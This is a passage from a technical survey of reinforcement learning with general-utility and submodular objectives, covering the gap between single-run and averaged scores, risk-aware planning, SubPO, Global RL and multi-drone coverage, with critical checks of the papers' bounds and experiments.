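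That condition can fail when the features are uncertain. Liu and colleagues consider an agent that explores by maximising the smallest eigenvalue of its information matrix (the E criterion), but the features that describe each state may change after training. Suppose two features carry equal information and an adversary can scale them down. Removing either feature reduces the smallest eigenvalue from 1 to 0, while halving both, the midpoint between those two options, reduces it only to 0.25. An algorithm that alternates between updating the adversary and the policy can therefore cycle without converging.

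A second algorithm discourages both sides from moving far in one round and looks one step ahead before each update. Liu and colleagues prove that it converges, but their proof assumes that the updates never point away from at least one solution. They tested the first algorithm on a safety task with a 70-million-parameter language model, and the second on a small synthetic environment. They designed these experiments to check convergence, which is a weaker test than checking whether a policy still performs well after its objective changes.

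## Average behaviour compared with a single run

The methods of the previous section score an average over infinitely many runs, so they cannot distinguish a drone that tosses a coin once and stays in place A or B for the whole run from one that alternates between the two. The average distribution has an entropy of ln 2 ≈ 0.693 in both cases, but every coin-flip run scores 0 and every alternating run scores 0.693. A team that can fly the drone only once would much prefer it to alternate.

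### Jensen's inequality

Write d̂ for the shares of time in one actual run, so that d is the average of d̂ over runs. If f is concave, Jensen's inequality gives

average of f(d̂) ≤ f(average of d̂) = f(d)

Entropy rises from 0 when a run spends no time in A to 0.693 when it spends half its time there, then falls back to 0 when it spends all its time there. Each coin-flip run spends either all or none of its time in A, so the average of the runs' entropies is 0. Averaging their shares of time first gives one half, which has an entropy of 0.693. An ordinary sum of rewards is linear in the share of time, so the order of averaging makes no difference.

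Mutti and colleagues write the inequality the other way round, with f(d) as the smaller side. This holds for a convex f, such as the squared distance from an expert's distribution, but reverses for a concave f, such as entropy. Designers minimise convex objectives and maximise concave ones, so in both cases a policy scores at least as well on the average distribution as it does on average over single runs.

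Their paper lists rewards with a limit on harm among the goals that have no gap, which is true only because the limit applies to the average. In the earlier wildlife survey, the even mix of plans met the limit on average, but every bold survey broke it. If each survey has to respect the limit, the team must always use the cautious plan and finds 5 nests instead of an average of 7.5.

### How much the designer can lose

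Suppose the agent will make n runs, and f scores their pooled distribution. Let π† be the best policy for n runs and π* the best policy for infinitely many. Mutti and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the n-run scores of these two policies differ by at most

4LT √(2S log(4T/δ)/n)

Here T is the number of steps in a run and S is the number of states. L limits how steep f is, so if the shares change by a total of x, the score changes by at most Lx. The proof shows that the pooled shares of n runs are probably close to their average. Each policy therefore scores about the same over n runs as over infinitely many, where π* scores at least as high as the other policy by definition.

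The bound is very loose. For a single six-step run in three states, with L = 1 and δ = 0.05, it is about 146, even though such a score can't vary by more than 2. The steps of the proof support a factor of 2L instead of 4LT, but the bound is then still about 12. Entropy doesn't meet the bound's assumption, because its slope is unbounded near zero. The useful part is the rate at which the bound shrinks, since four times as many runs halve it.

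Mutti and colleagues also solved three tiny problems exactly and compared the two policies over 1,000 single runs each.

| Test | Steps | Score | Best policy for a single run | Best policy for the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration of three states | 6 | Entropy | Visited the states evenly in every run | Chose at random in all three states, and some runs were uneven |
| Choice between risky and safe investments | 5 | CVaR with α = 0.4 | Reacted to how earlier investments had turned out | Ignored the past, and some runs did worse than necessary |
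| Imitation of an expert who spends 1/3 and 2/3 of the time in two states | 12 | Divergence from the expert's shares | Matched the expert exactly in every run | Missed the expert's shares in some runs |

CVaR, or conditional value at risk, is the average over the worst share α of outcomes. The paper applies it to the reward of a single run, which is one number and has no worst 40%, so it is unclear what the second test measures. The environments are deliberately very simple. The results show that the gap can arise in simple problems, but give little evidence of its usual size.

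### Why the best policy remembers the run

*The Importance of Non-Markovianity in Maximum State Entropy Exploration* (Mutti, De Santi and Restelli, 2022) describes an agent that starts between two rooms, with just enough time to visit every spot in both. After exploring one room, it is back in the middle. A policy that depends only on the current position can toss a fair coin there each time. This covers the rooms evenly on average, but half of all runs cover one room twice and miss the other. An agent that remembers which room it explored first goes to the other one next, so it covers both in every run.

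As with the toy drone, a clock would be enough if the agent's movements involved no chance. *Solving General-Utility Markov Decision Processes in the Single-Trial Regime with Online Planning* (Santos, Sardinha and Melo, 2025) proves that in some problems a policy with a clock beats every policy without one, and a policy with full memory beats every policy that has only a clock.

The policy with memory never needs to randomise. Given the run so far, each action leads to some expected final score, and choosing at random only averages those scores, which can't beat the best of them. A memoryless policy can use randomness to make up for its lack of memory, but it does worse. If each room counts as one state, the coin toss in the middle gives an expected entropy of 0.347, while a policy with memory always gets 0.693. Mutti and colleagues prove that some loss of this kind always occurs at points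 where every optimal memoryless policy has to randomise.

Finding the best policy for a single run is NP-hard. Santos and colleagues show this with the subset-sum problem of deciding whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a target. The agent passes the numbers one at a time and takes or leaves each. Its cost is the squared difference between its total and the target. If the numbers are 4, 7, 9 and 15 and the target is 19, the agent has to find 4 + 15. An agent with the average-distribution objective can take each number with probability 19/35. Its average total is then 19, so its cost is zero without any search, but only about 6% of its runs hit the target.

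### The number and length of runs

Pooling several runs reduces the gap. For the coin-flip drone, the expected entropy of the pooled visits rises as follows.

| Runs pooled | Expected entropy | Shortfall from 0.693 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.693 |
| 2 | 0.347 | 0.347 |
| 4 | 0.541 | 0.152 |
| 10 | 0.640 | 0.053 |
| 100 | 0.688 | 0.005 |

*The Number of Trials Matters in Infinite-Horizon General-Utility Markov Decision Processes* (Santos, Sardinha and Melo, 2024) proves that if a cost curves everywhere by at least some amount c, the gap with K runs is at least c/(2K) times the sum of the variances of the shares from run to run. For the coin-flip drone, this lower limit is 0.25/K, about half the actual shortfall when K is large. If all of a policy's runs have the same shares, the variance is zero and there is no gap.

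Longer runs do not always close the gap between a single run and the average. Mutti and colleagues had suggested that the gap fades when runs are infinitely long, but Santos and colleagues show that this depends on the environment and on discounting. Without discounting, the gap disappears if every policy eventually leads the agent into a single set of states that it keeps revisiting, because any infinitely long run then spends the same share of its time in each state as the average. The gap can remain if different runs can lock the agent into different parts of the environment, as happens with the coin-flip drone.

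With discounting, the gap can remain no matter how long the run is, because later steps get little weight. At a discount factor of 0.9, the first 22 steps get about 90% of the total weight. When Santos and colleagues added a small chance of jumping from any state to any other, the gap disappeared in their undiscounted tests but not in the discounted ones.

We can infer little about short runs from the result for infinite ones. If the drone has a 1% chance of drifting to the other place at each step, it stays in one place throughout 83% of 20-step flights.

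With a handful of runs, it also matters whether each run can take account of the others. *Convex Reinforcement Learning in Finite Trials* (Mutti, De Santi and colleagues, 2023) shows that runs made one after another, or at the same time with perfect communication, are equivalent to one larger single run. This equivalence does not hold without communication, and the best policy may then have to be random. Suppose two identical drones must each choose one of two valleys. If they fly in turn or share a radio, they can cover both valleys, which gives an entropy of 0.693. Without a radio, any deterministic rule sends both to the same valley and gives an entropy of 0, while separate coin tosses give an average of 0.347.

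The gap therefore matters most when a policy gets only one real attempt. Mutti and colleagues give the examples of a trading strategy that is used in the market only once and a robot that trains in many simulations but has to work in the physical world. An ecologist with one field season is in the same position.

Many runs can make up for incomplete data in each run only if the designer pools their results. Suppose half the patients in a drug study give only early blood samples and the other half give only late ones. The pooled data cover both periods, which may be enough to estimate how the drug behaves in a typical patient. But a doctor who wants to set each patient's dose from that patient's own samples lacks either the early or the late samples for every patient, and adding more patients would not supply them.

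### Planning with a record of visits

To plan for a single run, Santos and colleagues extend the state with a record of past visits. The record has one entry for each state-action pair, and a visit at step t adds γ^t to the matching entry, where γ is the discount factor. The loss is zero until the last step, when f gives the loss for the finished record. Stopping after H steps adds an error of at most 8Lγ^H, which is about 0.0002L for γ = 0.9 and H = 100.

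This is a variant of treating the whole history as the state, and it doesn't reduce the number of states. With γ = 0.9, any two different histories produce different records, because one can work out from the discounts when each visit took place. The record's advantage is that the agent can update it with one addition per step.

There are too many records to plan for all of them, so the agent plans only from the one it has reached. It uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from game-playing programs. Before each move, the agent simulates many continuations, explores the promising ones more often, and picks the action with the best results. In the tests, it ran 4,000 simulations per move. The table shows average costs over ten runs in three standard test environments, where lower is better.

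| Task | Random actions | Best policy for the average | Tree search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration, Frozen Lake | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Exploration, Taxi | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| Exploration, Mountain Car | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| Imitation, Frozen Lake | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Imitation, Taxi | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Imitation, Mountain Car | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.04 |

Tree search also performed best in three smaller problems. In the exploration tasks above, the best policy for average behaviour was barely better than random actions on single runs. But tree search needs a simulator of the environment, and the record becomes unwieldy when there are many states and actions. The next section covers scores with diminishing returns, which have more structure for an algorithm to use.

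### Risk across runs

The expected score of a single run is still an average, so it can be high even if a few runs are disastrous. *Risk-Aware General-Utility Markov Decision Processes* (Santos, Vital and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that should divide its time evenly between three rooms. Moving between rooms 0 and 1 is safe, but trying to get from room 1 to room 2 may permanently wreck the robot.

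Suppose a mission that includes room 2 has a 20% chance of wrecking the robot almost at once, which leaves the entropy close to 0. Otherwise the entropy is ln 3 = 1.099, so the average is about 0.879. Alternating between the safe rooms always gives 0.693. A designer who cares only about the average should send the robot to room 2, but one who has a single robot may prefer the safe rooms.

Santos and colleagues express such preferences with the entropic risk measure. For a random cost z, in this case minus the entropy, it is

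ERM(z) = (1/β) ln E[exp(βz)]

The exponential gives bad outcomes extra weight. The measure approaches the ordinary average as β approaches zero, and the worst possible cost as β grows.

| β | Risk-adjusted score with room 2 | Score in the safe rooms |
|---|---|---|
| near 0 | 0.879 | 0.693 |
| 1 | 0.762 | 0.693 |
| 2 | 0.621 | 0.693 |
| 5 | 0.319 | 0.693 |

The preference switches at a β of about 1.5. This threshold depends on the units of the score, so a designer who measures entropy in bits instead of nats needs a different β for the same attitude to risk.

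Whatever the choice of β, the objective in this example also rewards reaching the wrecked state, because that state adds to entropy like any other. When 20% of missions end there, the average distribution has an entropy of 1.379, compared with 1.099 for a robot that never breaks. The highest-entropy average distribution would wreck a quarter of the robots. When single runs are scored instead, a robot gets the maximum score if it explores the three rooms evenly and breaks down three quarters of the way through its mission, because it has divided its time evenly between four states. The designer has to leave the wrecked state out of the score.

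Minimising the entropic risk measure is the same as minimising the average of exp(βz), because taking a logarithm doesn't change which policy is best. Each run therefore still has a fixed score, and tree search on the record of visits still works. The new solver, ERM-MCTS, compares actions by the entropic risk of their simulated costs instead of the mean, and subtracts a bonus from the estimated cost of rarely tried actions. Its estimate converges to the best achievable risk as the number of simulations grows.

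In one test, an agent explored a 10 × 10 grid with 20 squares of difficult terrain. At each step on such a square, it had a 10% chance of getting stuck and, once stuck, a 1% chance per step of getting free. Over 128 runs, increasing β from 0.001 to 1,000 cut the worst cost from 0.93 to 0.48 but raised the average from 0.167 to 0.30. At β = 1,000, the agent was cautious enough to avoid the difficult terrain altogether.

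In another test, the agent had to fetch two resources from a grid with enemies. At the highest β no enemy ever defeated it, but in 82% of runs it brought back either nothing or only the less important resource. In an imitation task, the most cautious agent put off difficult terrain until late in the run, when getting stuck would reduce its discounted return less. Delaying the risk in this way may not be what a designer means by caution.

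At β = 1,000, with 1,024 simulations per move, the estimated risk of an action is within 0.007 of the worst cost in its simulations. Even this very cautious setting therefore doesn't protect against disasters that the simulator produces too rarely to appear in those simulations.

CVaR lets the designer set more directly how many bad runs to consider. For the robot above, the worst 40% of missions to room 2 are all the wrecked ones and an equal number of successes. These missions average 0.55, so the safe rooms are again better. Santos and colleagues leave the use of CVaR with general functions of the visits to future work.

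The problem is simpler when the risk depends only on a run's total reward. *Policy Gradients for Cumulative Prospect Theory in Reinforcement Learning* (Lepel and Barakat, 2024) proves that the policy then needs only the current state, the time and the total reward so far. This result covers CVaR and models of how people overestimate the chance of rare events. Under those models, the best policy may have to be random even with full memory. The total reward so far isn't enough for entropy, because two runs with the same total may have visited different states.

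## Rewards on the whole set of states visited in one run

A trajectory-level reward assigns a number to the set of visits in a run. De Santi and colleagues show that these rewards include every score in the previous section, where a single run's score depended on how it divided its time between states. Finding the best policy for trajectory-level rewards is NP-hard in general. But in many useful cases, the value a visit adds can only fall, or can only rise, as the run collects more visits, and algorithms can exploit this.

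### Diminishing and increasing returns

A visit is again a pair of a time step and a state, and Δ(x | B) is the marginal gain of visit x, given a set B of other visits. A score F is submodular if

Δ(x | A) ≥ Δ(x | B)

whenever B contains all of A and x is not in B. The score is supermodular if the inequality always points the other way, and additive if the two sides are always equal. Most of the guarantees below also require F to be monotone, which means that an extra visit never lowers the score.

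Designers can often build a submodular score from simple parts. Dutta, Gharesifard and Smith (2026) list several rules for this in *Submodular Optimization with Applications to Decision and Control*. Adding submodular scores with non-negative weights gives another submodular score. So does applying a non-decreasing concave function, such as a square root or a cap, to a monotone submodular score. These two rules show that the quota score from the item-collection task is submodular, because the number of items from each group is additive, the quota caps that number, and the score adds the capped numbers.

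Some tasks combine both patterns. De Santi and colleagues' score for diverse and complementary states adds a submodular coverage term to a supermodular synergy term. Any set function can be written as the sum of a submodular and a supermodular function, but an algorithm that relies on the two parts can be used only when both are known.

Curvature measures how far a submodular score is from a plain sum:

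c = 1 − min over x of Δ(x | all other visits) / F({x})

The fraction compares what a visit adds when it comes last with what it adds alone. Suppose a scientist can take up to four readings of a quantity with variance 1, each with noise that also has variance 1. The information after n readings is ½ ln(1 + n), so the four readings add 0.347, 0.203, 0.144 and 0.112 nats. The last gain is 32% of the first, so c = 0.68. In the toy nest survey, a repeat visit adds nothing, so c = 1. c is also 1 for any coverage score in which other visits can make a useful visit worthless.

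For a supermodular score, the fraction is the other way up, because the last gain is now the largest:

k = 1 − min over x of F({x}) / Δ(x | all other visits)

In the molecule example, the score was the square of the number of atoms from a favoured set. With four such atoms, the first adds 1 to the score and the last adds 7, so k = 1 − 1/7 ≈ 0.86.

### What the summed reward guarantees

Suppose a designer ignores the interactions and gives each visit a fixed reward equal to its score alone, F({x}). Let H be the sum of these rewards over a run. By the definition of curvature, every run satisfies

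(1 − c)H ≤ F ≤ H

A policy that maximises the expected value of H therefore has a true score of at least 1 − c times its H. Its H is at least as high as the H of the best policy for F, which is at least that best policy's true score. The maximising policy therefore achieves at least a fraction 1 − c of the best possible score. Zolfimoselo and colleagues prove a more general version that allows the best policy to depend on the full history of the run.

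For the curvature of the four repeated readings, the guarantee is 32% of the optimum, but actual results can be much better. In the two-site example, the fourth reading at site 1 gains only 17% as much as the first, so the guarantee is 17%. Maximizing the summed reward put all four readings at site 1, which yielded 1.417 of a possible 1.648 nats, or 86%.

When c = 1, the guarantee is zero, and maximizing the summed reward can give very poor results. If nests are spread evenly, a drone that hovers for 40 steps scores a fortieth as much as one that sees a new area at every step.

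### Why there is no general guarantee

A better algorithm can't remove this problem in every case. As noted in the first section, Prajapat and colleagues proved that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a constant fraction of the best score for every submodular reward. Their proof adapts an argument that Chandra Chekuri and Martin Pál published in 2005, which starts from the group Steiner tree problem. Given a road network and several groups of places, the task in that problem is to find the shortest connected set of roads that reaches at least one place in each group.

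Suppose a fast algorithm could always find a run with at least half the best possible score. If the score is the number of groups the run touches, and the run is allowed enough steps to touch them all, the algorithm finds a run that touches at least half of them. Each further run on the untouched groups at least halves their number, so ten runs are enough for 1,000 groups. A walk out and back along the shortest tree that touches every group is at most twice as long as the tree. Each run can be limited to that length, so the ten runs together are at most 20 times as long as the tree.

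In general, this factor grows in proportion to the logarithm of the number of groups. Earlier work proved that a fast algorithm can't do much better than the square of the logarithm, so the supposed algorithm can't exist. The argument works for any constant fraction, not just one half. If OPT is the best possible score, the argument also rules out a guarantee of OPT / (log OPT)^(1−γ) for any γ above zero.

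The proof assumes that some problems in NP have no quasi-polynomial algorithm, not even a randomized one that never gives a wrong answer. An algorithm is quasi-polynomial if its running time on a problem of size n is at most 2 to the power of some polynomial in log n.

### Submodular policy optimisation

Prajapat and colleagues' training method, submodular policy optimisation or SubPO, is a form of policy gradient. Algorithms of this kind run the current policy many times and make an action more likely if good results tend to follow it. Standard versions give each action credit for all the rewards that come after it. SubPO replaces those rewards with marginal gains, so the gradient is the average over runs of

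Σᵢ ∇ log π(aᵢ | sᵢ) × [ sum of the marginal gains after action i − b ]

Here π(aᵢ | sᵢ) is the probability of the action taken at step i, and ∇ log π is the direction to adjust the policy in to make that action more likely. The baseline b is an estimate of the gains still to come. Subtracting it makes the estimated gradient less noisy without changing its average.

The toy drone's hovering run and tour from the first section show the effect.

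| Run | Action | Credit from summed rewards | Credit from marginal gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hovering | Meadow to forest | 6 + 6 + 6 = 18 | 6 + 0 + 0 = 6 |
| Hovering | Stay in forest | 6 + 6 = 12 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| Hovering | Stay in forest | 6 | 0 |
| Tour | Meadow to forest | 6 + 3 + 1 = 10 | 6 + 0 + 1 = 7 |
| Tour | Forest to meadow | 3 + 1 = 4 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| Tour | Meadow to marsh | 1 | 1 |

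Once the drone is over the forest, staying earns 12 and leaving earns 4 if rewards are summed, but staying earns 0 and leaving earns 1 if only marginal gains count. Returning to the meadow adds no new nests but gets credit for leading to the marsh. Prajapat and colleagues describe SubPO as greedily maximising marginal gains, but it is less short-sighted than the scientist in the two-site example, who never crossed because crossing yielded no immediate information.

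The gradient formula works for any set function, not only submodular ones, and the algorithm needs only sampled runs and their scores. The policy can be memoryless or can use a neural network that takes the history as input.

Prajapat and colleagues prove that one of the best memoryless policies with a clock is always deterministic, because a state that includes the time step can occur only once per run. The memoryless agent between two rooms in the previous section had no clock, so it had to toss a coin.

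Any deterministic policy that depends only on the state is optimal for some additive reward, so this policy is too. But finding that reward is as hard as solving the original problem, so knowing that it exists doesn't help the designer.

Prajapat and colleagues prove stronger guarantees for environments in which each place has an action that leads there from anywhere, with a limited chance of landing at random somewhere else. If the policy depends only on the time step, a variant of the Frank–Wolfe method achieves 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best score. Any gradient method that settles at a stationary point, where no small change helps, achieves at least half. These results extend the classical guarantee for choosing readings freely, but they don't cover an agent that has to pass through some places to reach others.

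The paper also states that SubPO achieves a fraction 1 − c of the best score in general environments. The proof has a gap, because it assumes that a stationary point of the submodular score is also a stationary point of the summed reward. The two-site example contradicts this if the scientist can move freely. At the even split, changing any reading lowers the information gain, but moving a reading from site 2 to site 1 raises the summed reward by 0.458. A policy that maximises the summed reward exactly does achieve the fraction 1 − c, so the guarantee gives no reason to prefer SubPO.

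### Tests of SubPO

The evidence for SubPO is therefore mostly experimental. Prajapat and colleagues tested it on six simulated tasks against a baseline that used the same training method with summed rewards. On the grid tasks, they trained one SubPO agent without memory and another that could see the whole run so far.

| Setting | Description of a state | Steps per run | Runs per update | Updates | Training time |
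|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid tasks | One of 900 cells | 40 | 500 | 150 | Under 20 minutes |
| Racing car | 6 numbers | 700 | 8 | About 6,000 | About 1 hour |
| Four-legged robot (Ant) | 30 numbers | 400 | 15 | About 20,000 | About 6 hours |

In the gorilla survey, the drone started at a random point on a map based on nest counts from the Kagwene Gorilla Sanctuary in Cameroon. The baseline hovered over a dense spot, as the first section described. The memoryless SubPO agent scored about as well as the one with memory and needed fewer runs, because it searched a smaller set of policies. Prajapat and colleagues found the same pattern on a uniform map, a map with two peaks and a random map with several peaks.

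The design task used the same nest density, but the agent did not know it in advance. It had to choose a route whose noisy readings would reveal as much as possible about it, measured by mutual information. Across ten environments with 20 training runs each, the baseline kept returning to one very uncertain region, even though repeated readings there added less and less information. The memoryless SubPO agent again matched the one with memory.

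Memory helped in item collection, where the agent gathered bananas, apples, strawberries and watermelons up to a quota for each. One action in ten was random, so the agent could not predict which items it would have by a given step. The agent with memory scored highest, and the memoryless agent scored slightly lower. The baseline kept revisiting rewarded states. This experiment also used ten random layouts with 20 training runs each.

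The memoryless SubPO agent failed most clearly in the two-room building from the first section, where it mainly explored one room. Prajapat and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of using sampled runs to find a timed route through both rooms.

The racing car had to drive around a track with 13 turns by controlling its throttle and steering. Its camera showed a 5-metre stretch of track, and the score was the total area it saw. The baseline car moved a little and then stayed near the start, while the SubPO car learned to complete the lap. Both results are averages over 20 training runs.

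The Ant had to control eight motors and explore a square field. At each position it covered the 5-by-5 patch of cells around it on a 400-by-400 grid. The baseline stood still, while the SubPO agent learned to walk and explore. Both the car and the Ant used memoryless policies. A full history of the car's states would have contained 4,200 numbers.

These last two comparisons show that SubPO can handle complicated control problems, but the baseline was easy to beat. The car and the Ant see a patch of the same size wherever they are, so a sum of single-state scores doesn't reward them for moving. Prajapat and colleagues acknowledge that a different additive reward could train the car. They also gave the car a penalty for hitting the walls and a reference path from a lap-time optimiser, which made training converge better. They report most results as learning curves, so the ranking of the methods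 is clearer than the size of the differences between them.

### Global RL

De Santi and colleagues take a different approach in Global RL. Their algorithm replaces the trajectory-level reward with a series of ordinary additive rewards. In a deterministic environment, it works as follows:

1. Start with any possible run.
2. Construct an additive reward whose sum equals F for the current run and is never higher than F for any other set of visits.
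3. Find the best run for this reward with an ordinary planner.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the score stops improving.

The true score never falls from the old run to the new one. The new run's true score is at least its additive score, which is at least the old run's additive score. The old run's additive score equals its true score.

To construct the reward for a submodular score F, the algorithm lists all possible visits, starting with those in the current run, and rewards each visit with its marginal gain given everything earlier in the list. For the current run, these rewards add up to exactly F. For another set of visits, they add up to at most that set's score, because the earlier visits in the list may include some outside the set, and with diminishing returns these can only reduce a visit's gain or leave it unchanged.

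Suppose the toy drone's current run is meadow, forest, forest, forest. The meadow at step 1 gets a reward of 3 and the forest at step 2 gets 6. All other visits to those areas get nothing, because the list already includes both. The first marsh visit in the list gets 1 and later ones get nothing. If that first marsh visit is at step 4, the planner finds the tour meadow, forest, meadow, marsh, which scores the maximum of 10.

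The result depends on the order of the list. If the marsh visit at step 2 comes before the one at step 4, the earlier visit gets the reward of 1, and collecting that reward means giving up the forest's 6. Hovering then remains the best run, with a score of 9, and the algorithm stops. De Santi and colleagues tried several ordering rules, including a greedy one, which did better when the run was just long enough to achieve a high score by a specific route.

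The construction for supermodular scores starts from the current run's score. It subtracts the marginal gain of each visit that the new run drops, given the rest of the current run, and adds what each new visit is worth alone. This is very cautious. For example, an agent designing a molecule might currently have two atoms from each of two favoured sets, for a score of 4 + 4 = 8. Swapping an atom from the second set for one from the first subtracts 3 and adds 1, so the additive score is 6, although the true score is 9 + 1 = 10. The agent therefore stays at 8, even though four atoms from one set would score 16.

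In a random environment, the algorithm averages these additive rewards over runs sampled from the current policy. A new policy can then be worse than the previous one. Both versions require the transition probabilities and the score, whereas SubPO can learn from a simulator. The planner returns a policy that chooses actions based on the current state and time step, but not on earlier states.

### Guarantees with synergy

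For a submodular score, De Santi and colleagues prove that a single round achieves at least a fraction 1 − c of the best score, the same guarantee as for the summed reward. For a supermodular score with curvature k, the guaranteed fraction is

(1 − 3k + k²) / (1 − k)

| Curvature k | Largest possible ratio of a visit's last gain to its first | Guaranteed share of the best score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 79% |
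| 0.2 | 1.25 | 55% |
| 0.3 | 1.43 | 27% |
| 0.38 | 1.61 | under 1% |

The guarantee reaches zero at k ≈ 0.382, where the other visited states can make a visit worth about 1.62 times what it is worth alone. The molecule example, with a ratio of 7, is far above this limit. For scores that combine both parts, the guarantee depends on both curvatures. With c = 0.3 and k = 0.1, the guarantee is 59%.

A better guarantee than the formula's may be possible, but only up to a limit. De Santi and colleagues prove that for every k, there is a combined score whose supermodular part has curvature k and for which no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee more than a fraction 1 − k of the optimum. At k = 0.3, this limit is 70%. The proof assumes only that P ≠ NP, which was still an open question in early December 2026.

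### Three tests on 400-state grids

De Santi and colleagues compared their algorithm with the best possible policy for the summed reward, so any advantage had to come from the objective and not from better training. They ran each task 20 times on a grid with 400 states and five actions.

| Task | Environment | Score | Result for Global RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment design | Deterministic | Mutual information | Nearly as good as the best policy with memory, and about level with SubPO |
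| Diversity and synergy | 10% chance of moving to a random neighbouring state | Coverage plus a synergy term | Well above the baseline |
| Safe exploration | Deterministic | Coverage plus a constant C if the run avoids all unsafe states | Well above the baseline |

Without the random moves, the algorithm found an optimal run in the synergy task, even though the synergy term was too strongly curved for any theoretical guarantee to apply. The guarantees don't cover the safe-exploration score either, because it isn't monotone. The designer also has to choose C for that score.

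In the design task, the score rose considerably over several rounds, although the guarantee covers only the first round. This rise is the best evidence for repeating the approximation instead of stopping at one additive reward. But a 400-state grid is small enough for an exact planner, so these experiments don't show how well the method would work for a robot like the Ant.

### Removing redundant states

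Long runs contain many similar states, and computing marginal gains for all of them takes time. Anand, Banerjee and Ali (2025), in *Scalable Submodular Policy Optimization via Pruned Submodularity Graph*, try to reduce this work by removing some states from each run before they update the policy. Their method, SGPO, scores the redundancy of state v relative to a retained state u by

w(u, v) = F(v | u) − F(u | all other states in the run)

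The value is low if v adds little to a run that already includes u, or if u is hard to replace. SGPO keeps a random sample of states, removes the roughly 65% of the others with the lowest values, and repeats the process on what is left. This would shrink a 700-step car run to about 160 states if the algorithm uses natural logarithms.

Anand and colleagues tested trained agents 100 times per environment. On the Ant task, SGPO covered 2,636 units and SubPO 2,612, a difference of less than 1%. The car trained with SGPO also needed fewer steps per lap. Some differences in their other four tests were larger.

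| Test | SubPO | SGPO |
|---|---|---|
| Graph, with repeat visits discouraged | 119.3 | 129.8 |
| Graph, with repeat visits at full value | 54.5 | 77.4 |
| Entropy, with interactions between states | 171.2 | 237.8 |
| Entropy, as a sum over single states | 379.1 | 386.2 |

The second and fourth rows use additive scores, so diminishing returns can't explain SGPO's advantage there. The 42% gain in the second row suggests that some other effect of pruning, or a difference in training, contributed.

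The paper's other claims have even less support. It asserts a constant-factor guarantee for SGPO under simplifying assumptions, but its theorems cover only running time and memory, hardness, and the gradient without pruning. Pruning states could bias the gradient, and the paper does not bound that bias. It is also unclear whether pruning saves any computation. The paper reports no measured running times, and by its own analysis, building the graph takes time proportional to the cube of the number of states in the run.

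### Teams of agents

If several drones share a survey, sending a second drone over a road adds as little as sending the first one over it again. In principle, a designer can treat the team as one agent, but 20 drones with 400 possible positions each have about 10^52 joint positions.

Ordinary curvature is also uninformative for teams. In Zolfimoselo and colleagues' traffic example, a drone at a junction watches all the roads that meet there. If four other drones are at the neighbouring junctions at the same moment, they already watch those roads, so the middle drone adds nothing. Curvature is therefore 1, however quickly the value of a road recovers after a visit.

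Their November 2026 paper introduces pre-window curvature, c_m, which is the largest fraction by which visits more than m steps ago can reduce the gain of a current visit. It ignores the overlap between drones at the same moment. In the traffic example, where β is the rate at which a road's value recovers,

c_m = e^(−β(m + 1))

as long as m is smaller than the number of steps in the run.

The algorithm, Greedy Windowed Policy Optimization (GWPO), plans for one drone at a time. The reward for each visit is its marginal gain, given the drone's own last m positions and simulated runs of the drones already planned. Each drone then flies using only its own current and recent positions. For a team, GWPO achieves at least (1 − c_m)/(2 − c_m) of the best score possible when every drone knows the full history of all the others, apart from a sampling error. For a single drone, the guaranteed fraction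 is 1 − c_m.

| Positions remembered, m | c_m for β = 0.4 | Guarantee for one drone | Guarantee for a team |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 33% | 25% |
| 1 | 0.45 | 55% | 36% |
| 3 | 0.20 | 80% | 44% |

More memory can bring the guarantee for a team close to 50% but not above it. If roads never recover, as in the nest survey, c_m stays at 1 for any memory shorter than the whole run, and the guarantee is zero. More memory also means more sequences to account for. With 400 positions and m = 3, there are about 26 billion sequences of four positions, although a drone with five possible moves at each step can produce at most 50,000 of them.

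Zolfimoselo and colleagues tested GWPO on a 20 × 20 road grid, with flights of 20 steps and 10,000 sets of starting positions. With 20 drones, longer memory improved the score most when roads recovered slowly. They also compared GWPO, with m = 3 and β = 0.4, to SubPO, whose policies could use the whole team's positions.

With equal computing time, the two methods scored about the same for up to six drones, and GWPO did better for ten or more. With 20 times as much computing time, SubPO scored up to 6% higher for teams of up to 15 drones but was still behind for 30.

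## Experiment design when the statistical model is wrong

The algorithms described so far maximise a score that the designer has chosen. In experiment design, this score comes from a statistical model of how readings depend on the unknown quantity. The experimenter uses the model both to decide where to measure and to interpret the readings. If the model is wrong, the readings that would reveal the mistake may look worthless, so the experimenter never takes them.

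A statistical model is misspecified if no setting of its parameters reproduces the process that generates the data. Information gain accounts for uncertainty about the parameters but assumes that some setting is correct. It therefore assigns no extra value to a measurement that could show that every setting is wrong.

### A straight line fitted to a curve

Suppose a scientist can measure at any point x from −1 to 1 and assumes that the outcome follows a straight line plus noise with variance σ². For n readings, the determinant of the information matrix is

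det M = [n Σx² − (Σx)²] / σ⁴

The D criterion makes this as large as possible by taking half the readings at −1 and half at 1. With four readings, the expression in brackets is 16 for this design and 8.9 for evenly spaced points. This design is a good choice if the relationship really is a straight line, because readings taken far apart give the most precise estimate of the slope.

Now suppose the true outcome is x². Ignoring noise, the readings at both ends equal 1, so the fitted line is flat at 1 and leaves no residuals (differences between the readings and the fit). At the centre, the line predicts 1 when the true outcome is 0, but the scientist has no reading there.

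More data of the same kind increases the scientist's confidence without correcting the error. The variance of the fitted line at x is σ²(1 + x²)/n, which is smallest at the centre, where the error is largest. With 100 readings and a noise standard deviation of 0.1, the standard error at the centre is 0.01, so the prediction there is wrong by 100 standard errors. The readings also don't affect where the scientist measures next, because M doesn't depend on their values, as in the two-site example.

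Part of the error comes from where the readings were taken, rather than from using a straight line. The best line for x² on this range is flat at 1/3 and has an average squared error of 0.089. The line fitted to the two ends has an error of 0.533, six times as much. Many evenly spread readings would have led to the best line. Box and Draper (1959), in *A Basis for the Selection of a Response Surface Design*, argued more generally for considering the bias from an inadequate model as well as the variance from noise.

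### Wrong assumptions about similarity

A model can also be wrong about how sites are related. Suppose the levels at two sites each have variance 1, the noise has variance 1, and the scientist can take two readings. The scientist assumes that the levels are independent, but their true correlation is 0.9.

| Readings | Assumed information gain | True information gain |
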